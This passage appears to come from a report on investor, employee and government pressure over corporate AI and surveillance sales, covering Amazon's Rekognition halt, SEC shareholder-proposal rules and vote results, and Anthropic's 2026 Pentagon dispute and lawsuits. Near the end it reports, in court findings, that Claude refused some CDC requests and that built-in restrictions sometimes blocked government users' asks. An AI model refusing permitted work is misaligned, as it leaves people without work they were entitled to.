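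A company that wants to keep a proposal off the ballot has to tell the SEC and the filer why. The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) lists 13 substantive grounds for exclusion. One covers "ordinary business operations", and a company might cite it by arguing that choosing customers is management's job. Since 1976, this exclusion has generally not applied to proposals that raise a significant policy issue. Companies traditionally asked SEC staff for a "no-action letter", in which the staff said they wouldn't recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. These letters weren't binding, but in practice they settled most disputes.

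If the proposal goes to a vote, the board usually prints a reply urging shareholders to reject it. Even a majority vote rarely binds the board, because in the SEC's view state law generally doesn't let shareholders order directors to act. A company can also refuse to print a repeat of a proposal if support in the last vote was too low. Since 2022, that has meant below 5% after one vote, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more.

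### Amazon's halt to police use of Rekognition

Amazon's Rekognition cloud service can compare a photo of a suspect with a database of mugshots and return the most likely matches. Amazon charges per image. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, paid about $7 a month for its searches. If 1,000 such offices had paid the same, Amazon would have earned about $84,000 a year. Refusing police customers would have cost Amazon almost nothing in current sales, though it may have hoped for much larger contracts later.

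Civil liberties groups publicised Amazon's sales of facial recognition to police in May 2018. In June, employees wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, asking him to stop the sales and to stop hosting Palantir, which worked for the immigration authorities. Amazon continued the sales. In October, an anonymous employee said more than 450 people had signed the letter. That was under 0.1% of Amazon's workforce, compared with nearly 5% at Google over Project Maven, although most of Amazon's employees worked in warehouses.

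Amazon shareholders voted on two proposals about facial recognition at the company's annual meeting in May 2019. One would have barred sales of the technology to government agencies without the board's approval. It won 2.42% of the vote, according to the full results published by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. The other asked for an independent study of the threat to civil liberties and won 27.55%. Amazon had repeatedly tried to stop shareholders from voting on the study, according to Open MIC, the non-profit that organised that proposal.

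Bezos controlled 16% of the shares, so if he opposed the study, about a third of the other votes supported it. Many investors evidently wanted to know more about the risk but didn't want to tell managers which customers to refuse. The proposed ban also received less than the 3% of votes that a first-time proposal then needed to be resubmitted, so Amazon could have kept it off the next ballot.

Amazon's defence was that all users must follow the law (Dastin, 2019, *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2% of shareholder vote*). On 10 June 2020 the company announced a one-year halt to police use of its facial recognition software, saying it hoped this would give Congress time to pass rules. Congress didn't, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the halt until further notice.

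Investors' votes explain little of Amazon's decision to halt. Most shareholders had voted against even a study, and they rejected further proposals on the subject two weeks before the halt. Employees had asked for almost exactly what Amazon eventually did, but Amazon had refused them for two years, and no new staff campaign explains why it changed its position that week.

Research on bias gave critics a better argument. In January 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published a test in which Amazon's Rekognition got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong 31% of the time and made no mistakes with lighter-skinned men. Amazon correctly objected that guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching two faces, but the finding still made people worry about wrongful arrests. Amazon kept selling to police for another 17 months, so the research can't explain when it stopped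 either.

The protests of 2020 can explain when Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software. A police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, in Minneapolis on 25 May, and demonstrations against police racism spread across the country. IBM announced on 8 June that it was leaving the facial recognition business. Amazon announced its suspension two days later, and Microsoft followed the day after that. Amazon's announcement didn't mention the protests, but they had made selling to police much more damaging to a company's reputation, while the revenue at stake remained tiny. The earlier campaigns probably mattered because they had already identified Rekognition as something to object to, and without them Amazon might have had no obvious product to suspend.

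The halt also covers only some uses. Amazon exempted organisations that look for trafficked and missing children. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project that used Rekognition to find nudity, weapons and explosives in images. Amazon replied that its halt covered only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. Amazon can also still rent computers to an agency that runs someone else's face-matching software, as the Israeli army's reported use of Amazon's cloud illustrates.

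### The SEC's withdrawal

In November 2025, SEC staff stopped ruling on most disputes over whether companies could exclude shareholder proposals. The change applied to the season from October 2025 to September 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Issues Statement Revising Its Role in the Shareholder Proposal Process* (2025). Companies could still obtain a letter of "no objection", but the staff no longer assessed their reasons for excluding a proposal. In August 2026 the staff stopped issuing those letters too (Brady, Breheny and colleagues, *SEC Staff Withdraws From the Shareholder Proposal Process*, 2026). Companies that exclude a proposal still have to give notice and reasons.

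Amazon's ballot shrank as soon as the policy changed. In 2025 the company tried to exclude 12 proposals. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, the filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven and none reached a vote, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Alphabet filed only one exclusion notice that year, so the new policy didn't lead every company to block more proposals.

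One proposal that Amazon left off its 2026 shareholder ballot asked whether the company's sales of AI and cloud services match its published principles on responsible AI. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network, reproduces the proposal in its *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*. The filers cited Project Nimbus and a Homeland Security database that Amazon is to host and that will use AI to process information about immigrants. Of the 2026 requests to Amazon, this one came closest to asking whether the company enforces its use restrictions.

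Shareholders can sue to get an excluded proposal back on the ballot. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) reports five such lawsuits in one month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. But a lawsuit costs far more than the few thousand dollars of shares needed to file a proposal, and the smallest investors are the least able to afford one.

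On 16 September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. It argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds its legal authority and that state law and companies' own governing documents should decide which proposals go on the ballot. McRitchie, a shareholder advocate, objects in *Lobby Day* (2026) that boards can often rewrite those documents without a shareholder vote. He also points out that the SEC estimates savings of about $49,000 per proposal but puts no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. That saving is trivial for the companies discussed here. Microsoft made $49,000 in operating income every 12 seconds in its 2025 financial year, based on the annual total of $128 billion reported by GeekWire.

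The SEC could take its final vote before the 2027 meetings. Microsoft has already agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). It did so in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that had filed a proposal on the subject, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026).

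### The votes from 2019 to 2026

Glass Lewis and PRI give vote results for Alphabet. Microsoft (2025) published its own count for its December 2025 meeting, and GeekWire covered earlier votes at Microsoft.

| Meeting | Request | Votes in favour | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2019 | No facial recognition sales to governments without board approval | 2.42% | Opposed |
| Amazon, 2019 | Independent study of facial recognition and civil rights | 27.55% | Opposed, after trying to block the vote |
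| Microsoft, 2022 | Proposal on military technology | Below 23% | Opposed |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Separate proposals on human rights and military applications | Both rejected | Opposed, citing existing safeguards |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | 14.29% | Opposed |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Report on risks from unethical use of data in AI | 12.37% | Opposed |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records | 27.48% | Opposed |
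| Microsoft, 2025 | Review of human rights checks and misuse by customers | 26.34% | Opposed |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 13.36% | Opposed |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on whether AI sales match its principles | No vote | Left off the ballot |
| Amazon, 2026 | AI advisory council focused on workers | 0.001% | Not adopted |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on risks from unethical use of data in AI | 12.3% | Not adopted |
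| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | Not adopted |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Review of human rights checks and misuse by customers | Vote due on 8 December | Printed on the ballot |

Amazon counted abstentions as votes against in its 2019 figures, while Microsoft leaves them out. Support for the proposed Rekognition study was 28.2% under Microsoft's method.

Amazon's shareholders have also voted on proposals about customer due diligence and facial recognition. Open MIC's *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023) calls the proposal for a report on customer due diligence one of the most successful at Amazon's 2023 meeting, though support was lower than in 2022. Open MIC suspected that companies had begun lobbying other investors to abstain.

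Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Part of the drop may reflect changes in what the filers asked for, since the average covers proposals ranging from climate reports to an advisory council that almost nobody supported. Support for the AI data proposal at Alphabet was nearly the same in 2025 and 2026.

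### What 12.3% means at Alphabet

Alphabet's founders held 52.9% of the votes at the 2026 meeting, though they own less than 20% of the company's economic value. Everyone else held 47.1%. If the founders opposed the report on AI data, its 12.3% came entirely from the others, and

12.3 ÷ 47.1 = 26.1%

of their votes supported it. That is close to what the human rights proposals won at Microsoft, where no founder has this kind of control.

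The true share was probably somewhat higher, because the 12.3% is a share of votes cast, while the 52.9% is the founders' share of all votes that exist. If the founders voted and holders of a tenth of all votes didn't, the founders cast 58.8% of the votes counted, and support among the other voters was about 30%.

Alphabet's founders control a majority of the votes, so they can defeat any proposal, even if every other shareholder supports it. Their control also makes it hard to keep a proposal on the ballot. After two votes, a proposal needs 15% of the total to be sure of a third, which takes about 32% of the votes the founders don't control. After three, it needs 25% of the total, or 53% of those other votes. Alphabet could therefore leave the request about AI data off its 2027 ballot, even though about a quarter of the other votes supported it.

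The accuracy of these adjusted figures depends on the assumption about how insiders voted, and campaigners have an incentive to quote them. The filers of Microsoft's 2026 proposal, for example, say that 56% of non-insider investors at Palantir voted for a human rights assessment.

### Who files and who decides

Religious orders, pension funds and small fund managers often file these proposals, but much larger institutions decide the result. In 2025, investors with $80 million of Microsoft shares, or roughly 160,000 shares at about $500 each, asked the company to review its human rights checks. Holders of 1.34 billion shares, more than 8,000 times as many, voted for the request at the meeting.

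The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, is the lead filer of the 2026 version. The filers' statement to other shareholders, *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (Investor Advocates for Social Justice, 2026), puts their combined holdings at more than $300 million. It cites immigration enforcement in the United States and surveillance in China as well as the Israeli military's use of Azure. Religious investors don't all agree on the proposal. Members of the Jewish Investor Network co-filed it, while JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, opposed the 2025 version as aligned with the movement to boycott Israel, according to GeekWire.

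Conservative investors also file AI proposals. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) names the filers of three such proposals at Alphabet's 2025 meeting as the National Legal and Policy Center, the fund manager Inspire Investing, and SHARE, a Canadian organisation that represents institutional investors. A company therefore can't tell from shareholders' support for a report on AI risks which uses they want restricted, if any.

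Voting advisers matter because large funds hold shares in thousands of companies and can't study every proposal. In 2025, the two main firms disagreed about the proposed review of Microsoft's human rights checks. Institutional Shareholder Services supported it, which GeekWire calls a rare endorsement for a first-time filing, and Glass Lewis opposed it. Glass Lewis says investors are reluctant to override a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy.

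Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced before Microsoft's 2025 meeting that it would vote for the proposal requesting a report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records, Reuters reported. The fund owned about 1.35% of Microsoft, or around 100 million shares, so it probably supplied one in every fourteen votes in favour.

The biggest index fund managers could supply the needed votes, but *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026) reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have pulled back from supporting environmental and social proposals amid disappointing results and a political backlash. The three together hold about a fifth of Microsoft. If they cast all their votes against the review of human rights checks, voting for it instead would have raised support from 26% to about 56%. An index fund can't sell Microsoft while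 the company remains in the index, so voting and private meetings are its main ways of pressing for change.

### Would another report duplicate existing oversight?

Boards usually reply that their policies and reports already cover the subject. Microsoft's board gave some version of this answer to all six outside proposals for its 2024 meeting, according to GeekWire. The answer has some merit, because a company that receives a dozen requests a year could spend a lot of time describing the same procedures in slightly different words.

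Microsoft's description of its checks was a poor answer to the 2025 proposal on customer misuse, because the filers had asked whether those checks worked. The checks had missed Unit 8200's archive, but a new report based on the same limited information might have missed it too, as Microsoft's first review did.

Alphabet had even less oversight in place. In October 2025 its board removed civil and human rights from the audit committee's duties. SHARE (2026) complained about this when it filed a proposal for formal AI oversight jointly with Parnassus Investments and PFA Pension, a Danish fund. Other companies, including Microsoft and Meta, had already made a board committee responsible for AI. Yet the proposal won only 3.7% of the vote, or about 8% of the votes outside the founders' control. Glass Lewis suggests that investors worried about overloading the audit committee. They may have agreed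 that someone on the board should be responsible for AI but disliked this way of doing it.

### Whether losing proposals change conduct

A proposal that passes can lead a company to act. In 2021, 77.97% of votes at Microsoft supported an assessment of its sexual harassment policies, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Touts $39.8B in Returns During Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2021), and an independent review followed. But boards can ignore majority votes, and some do. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of proposals that won majority support between 1997 and 2004. The share that companies carried out nearly doubled after 2002, but only to just over 40%.

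In the best-known case of a losing campaign getting results, activists put two proposals to General Motors in 1970 about its social responsibilities. Both won less than 3% of the vote. Within months, the company had appointed its first African-American director and created board committees to supervise its environmental and social work. The campaign drew heavy publicity, which may have mattered more than the vote.

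McRitchie lists newer evidence, including research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe in which passing a governance proposal is associated with a 1.3% rise in the share price. The research compares proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, so it is evidence that winning matters, but it does not measure the effect of losing with 26% of the vote. Governance proposals also concern matters such as directors' elections, where a change rarely means turning customers away.

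Campaigners argue that a proposal can be useful whatever percentage of the vote it wins. Kelly Poole of As You Sow, a group that files climate proposals, told Raimonde that a proposal lets investors signal concern and educate others about a risk. But Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group that used shareholder pressure to hold companies to their climate promises, closed in May 2026 after concluding that the approach "only works at the margins".

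Amazon's record fits either view. Its employees' climate proposal lost in 2019 with about 30% of the vote. Four months later, the day before a planned employee walkout, the company promised to reach net-zero emissions by 2040. The proposal for a Rekognition study won nearly as much support, but Amazon did not act until a year later, during a national crisis. In both cases the vote was one of several pressures, and Amazon acted when something more urgent happened.

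Microsoft announced its stricter human rights checks six months after the vote, but it was already finishing its second review of the Israeli military's use of its services and might have announced them without the vote. The filers have put the request to shareholders again, objecting that the promised steps have no deadlines and that Microsoft hasn't explained how it reached the review's findings.

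## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the US military's use of Claude, and it lost a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and tried to stop every military contractor from doing business with it, which threatened far more revenue than the lost contract. Some investors pressed Anthropic to calm the dispute, while employees of rival companies publicly supported it. Anthropic kept both limits, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

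### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude in ways ordinary customers could not, including to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But it banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

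Anthropic had no way to enforce these limits itself, because it couldn't see what the military typed into Claude and couldn't alter a model or switch it off after delivery. If the Pentagon had broken either limit, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits on different grounds. On surveillance, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed to the legal gap described earlier, which lets agencies buy Americans' personal data and profile them with AI. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable to choose targets alone. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to help the Pentagon improve the models. Better models would weaken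 this objection, but they would also make his case against surveillance stronger.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic agreed to give up most of them, but not these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put the clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

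Relations worsened after American forces used Claude, which they accessed through Palantir, in the operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. A senior official claimed that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether the model was used in the raid, and that the way the executive asked implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners outside routine technical discussions. Axios reported both accounts in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*.

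Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it. He refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

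The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here".

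### Why the label threatened more than the contract

The contract could pay at most $100 million a year on average, or roughly half a percent of Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at about $19 billion a year, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*.

Hegseth's announcement, however, threatened sales to customers who had no part in the dispute. A software company with one small Pentagon contract would have had to choose between that contract and Claude. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, and many large companies sell something to the military. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, all investors in Anthropic, were also military suppliers. Amazon also provided computing that Anthropic needed to serve its other customers, so the ban, read literally, could have interrupted sales to people with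 no military connection.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that full enforcement could cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $3 billion, for instance, would be 30 times the most Anthropic could earn from the contract in a year.

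The profit rule set out earlier assumes that a customer who dislikes a restriction can withdraw only its own business, but the Pentagon could also threaten to take away other customers' business. On these figures, a company that cared only about short-term profit would probably have signed.

The formal letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter applied only when they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of them were unaffected. He had an interest in reassuring them, but the text of the law supported his account.

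### Investors wanted less confrontation

Several investors tried to calm the dispute. According to Reuters, Amodei discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, while the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq talked to Anthropic's executives and to other investors about possible solutions. Some investors approached their contacts in the Trump administration. Their main aim was to prevent a ban covering every Pentagon contractor. Some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

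Many of the investors stayed silent in public. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, reports that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. One investor feared that speaking out would make matters worse, and another said Anthropic had asked for silence, so this is poor evidence that investors opposed the refusal. Amazon could also let a trade group speak for it. The group, which includes Amazon and Nvidia, told Hegseth on 4 March that it was concerned about the label, without naming Anthropic.

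The investors who did speak openly disagreed with one another. Mathews (2026) interviewed only six of Anthropic's more than 270 investors for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, and Amazon's opinion mattered more than any of theirs. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he "did not agree" with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but said that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the company to benefit, and thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't.

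The investors may have influenced Amodei's tone. On 5 March he apologised for the tone of a leaked memo to staff in which he had called OpenAI's safety arrangements with the Pentagon "safety theater". But he was still talking to the Pentagon and had his own reasons to apologise. Anthropic kept both limits, and none of these accounts describes an investor threatening to withhold money. Some investors told Reuters that Amodei couldn't be seen to give in without alienating employees and consumers. By early June Anthropic had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion, according to Particle News, up from $380 billion in February.

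### Letters from rivals' employees

The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. In the week of the deadline, some employees of the two companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They thought the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that another would give in, which worked only if "none of us know where the others stand".

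More than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed by the evening of 26 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. They made up less than 0.1% of Alphabet's workforce and at least 0.4% of OpenAI's, which Axios put at fewer than 10,000 people. The organisers verified signatures but let people withhold their names. The total was nearly 900 by 10 March, but it isn't clear how many had signed before OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February. Google signed its own agreement in April, so neither company did what the signers asked.

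Worker groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, including No Azure for Apartheid and the Alphabet Workers Union, wrote a second letter. They asked their employers to reject the Pentagon's demands as well, and to disclose their contracts with the immigration authorities. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) also quotes the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which called Anthropic's two limits "a bare minimum of responsible conduct".

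On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued the government, more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees filed a court brief supporting the company (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing Anthropic would damage the whole American AI industry. The brief had a more visible effect than the open letter. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, cited the brief to support her finding that the government's actions would discourage public debate about AI.

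There is less evidence about Anthropic's own staff. A source told Axios in February that some of the company's engineers were uneasy about working with the Pentagon. After Amodei refused, defence officials suspected that his statement was partly meant for employees upset about the Venezuelan operation, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). There is no public record of staff threatening to leave if he signed, though they may not have needed to, because he could guess how they would react. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, observe that giving in could have cost him the trust of researchers who had joined because of the company's promises about safety. The fear of losing them probably made refusing easier to justify. But Amodei had held to both limits since the talks began, so it is hard to separate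 his employees' influence from his own convictions.

### Consumers switched apps, but how many paid?

Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store on Monday 2 March, ahead of ChatGPT. It also reached first place on Android that week. Anthropic said in a statement to Mathews that more people had signed up that Monday than on any previous day, but it didn't give a number.

These figures are evidence of a burst of interest, but they don't show how much Anthropic gained from it. An app can lead a download chart for a day because people are curious, and each new free user adds to the company's computing bill. The figures also don't show how many people cancelled ChatGPT, since someone can install Claude and keep paying OpenAI. Anthropic would have needed about 417,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year to replace $100 million of contract revenue, and 12.5 million to replace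 $3 billion.

Consumers can't have caused Anthropic's refusal, because the rush to Claude came after it. Some of Anthropic's investors believed that consumers' support made it harder for the company to change its mind, and they may have been right.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February. OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the agreement let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", so how strong the red lines were depended on the rest of the agreement's wording.

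On 2 March, after criticism of their agreement, OpenAI and the Pentagon added clearer language on surveillance. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives both versions. The original barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law. The new wording bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought, Amodei's main example of a lawful but dangerous practice. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

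| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even where lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No use in fully autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Automated decisions | No separate limit in the dispute | No high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval under the same rules |
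| Enforcement | Contract only; no view of military use | Model runs in the cloud with OpenAI's filters; cleared OpenAI staff involved |

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is stricter than OpenAI's, which applies only where some other rule requires human control. OpenAI says its contract locks in the laws and policies of early 2026, so later changes can't loosen it. The published text cites a dated Pentagon directive on testing autonomous weapons, but the clause on human control refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no date. A court might therefore have to decide which version of the policy applies.

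OpenAI also relies on its models running only in data centres, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This makes it harder to use the models in such weapons but may not prevent it, because a weapon with a reliable data link could use a model in a distant data centre.

OpenAI is better able to enforce its restrictions because it can run and update its own filters, whereas Anthropic had no way to detect a breach. This makes the Pentagon's case against Anthropic look odd. Michael's memo justifying the label warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, although Anthropic had no access to the models it had delivered. By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon then let OpenAI keep control of its safety systems while the military uses its model.

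OpenAI presented the March changes as a clarification and didn't credit its employees for them. Staff, customers and outside critics had all objected within the same few days, so it's impossible to tell whose objections mattered most. At least one senior employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, still found the agreement unacceptable and resigned over it. Nolan reports that Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, said surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human approval "deserved more deliberation than they got".

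OpenAI also told the government that it shouldn't label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer the same terms to every AI company. Michael said he wanted the same thing, because the military needed more than one supplier (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI gave up little by supporting Anthropic, since it had already signed its own deal, but it did publicly contradict an important new customer.

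### The argument over a supplier's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The argument that an elected government should make such decisions also came up in Google's dispute with its employees. The Pentagon also had a practical complaint, that officials couldn't be sure which uses the two limits covered. For example, it's unclear whether a weapon counts as fully autonomous if a model selects targets and an officer has ten seconds to approve each one. The senior official who spoke to Axios said that negotiating such cases one at a time with a supplier was unworkable.

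Michael also said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. Anthropic could see this as flexibility, but to the Pentagon it meant asking a company's permission in the middle of an operation. The objection is reasonable, and it applies more strongly to limits with exceptions than to absolute limits, which leave the supplier nothing to decide once the contract is signed.

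Amodei replied that the military makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He described the two limits as broad categories of use that both sides could settle in advance. His argument about unreliable weapons was the kind manufacturers routinely make when they specify what their products can't safely do. But on surveillance, he wanted to rule out something that might work well and be legal, so Anthropic was asking for a stricter rule than Congress had passed.

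The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, accepting the limits would have changed little for the military in practice. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run Project Maven, called the limits reasonable and said he had more sympathy for Anthropic than he'd had for Google in 2018. His support suggests that some experienced officers could work with such terms, though it doesn't settle who should decide.

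Even if the government is right about who should decide, it could have bought another model, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. The courts therefore had to consider the punishment that followed Anthropic's refusal as well as whether the Pentagon could insist on its terms.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two different laws. On 26 March, Judge Lin in California suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and one version of the label. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other version. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

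Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, and Anthropic won on almost everything. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. One of her reasons was that officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and were discussing how to use its Mythos model. She also found that Hegseth had no legal power to make contractors boycott the company. But the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude by lawful means, as MeriTalk notes.

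The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. He pointed out that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

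The judges disagreed partly because they were applying different laws. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in the appeals case covers manipulation by "any person", so it is easier to apply to an American company with no hostile intent. The judges also saw the facts differently. Lin considered Claude's refusal of requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency. She noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas saw restrictions built into a model as a reason to worry about relying on it at all.

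On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* predicted that the court would probably grant it.

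At the start of December, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but couldn't enforce the wider boycott. If the appeals ruling stands, other AI companies will have to consider that refusing a contract term could get them excluded from military supply chains, as well as losing them the contract. Most models refuse some requests, so the court's reasoning about built-in restrictions could apply to them too.

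### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The direct loss was small. If the Pentagon had spent evenly up to the contract's limit, Anthropic could have received at most about $83 million in the ten months of 2026 after the refusal. It earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, roughly 400 times as much. Anthropic also lost work for other agencies and for some government contractors, though it hasn't published a total.

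The feared loss of $2–5 billion would have been 4–10% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue, which would be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter only matched the third. Quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion in the first months after the dispute, with no sign of damage on this scale. But Lin suspended the boycott after only 27 days, so this growth doesn't show that Anthropic could have survived the full ban unharmed. It also doesn't show that the refusal helped sales, because demand for AI was rising quickly anyway.

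The dispute had probably cost Anthropic between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars by December, mostly in defence work. The upper end is a guess, because customers who quietly choose another supplier aren't counted. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protection. Like SpaceX's warnings about Grok, these describe possible losses, not measured ones.

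Anthropic risked billions in sales in February when it refused a specific demand to drop two limits that it couldn't enforce. It didn't know then that a judge would suspend the boycott. The refusal is better evidence that Anthropic was willing to lose revenue than its ban on Chinese-controlled companies, which also protected it from competitors. Refusing brought some commercial benefits, such as publicity and the loyalty of its researchers, but they were uncertain and probably worth much less than the sales at risk.

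### Asking governments instead of employers

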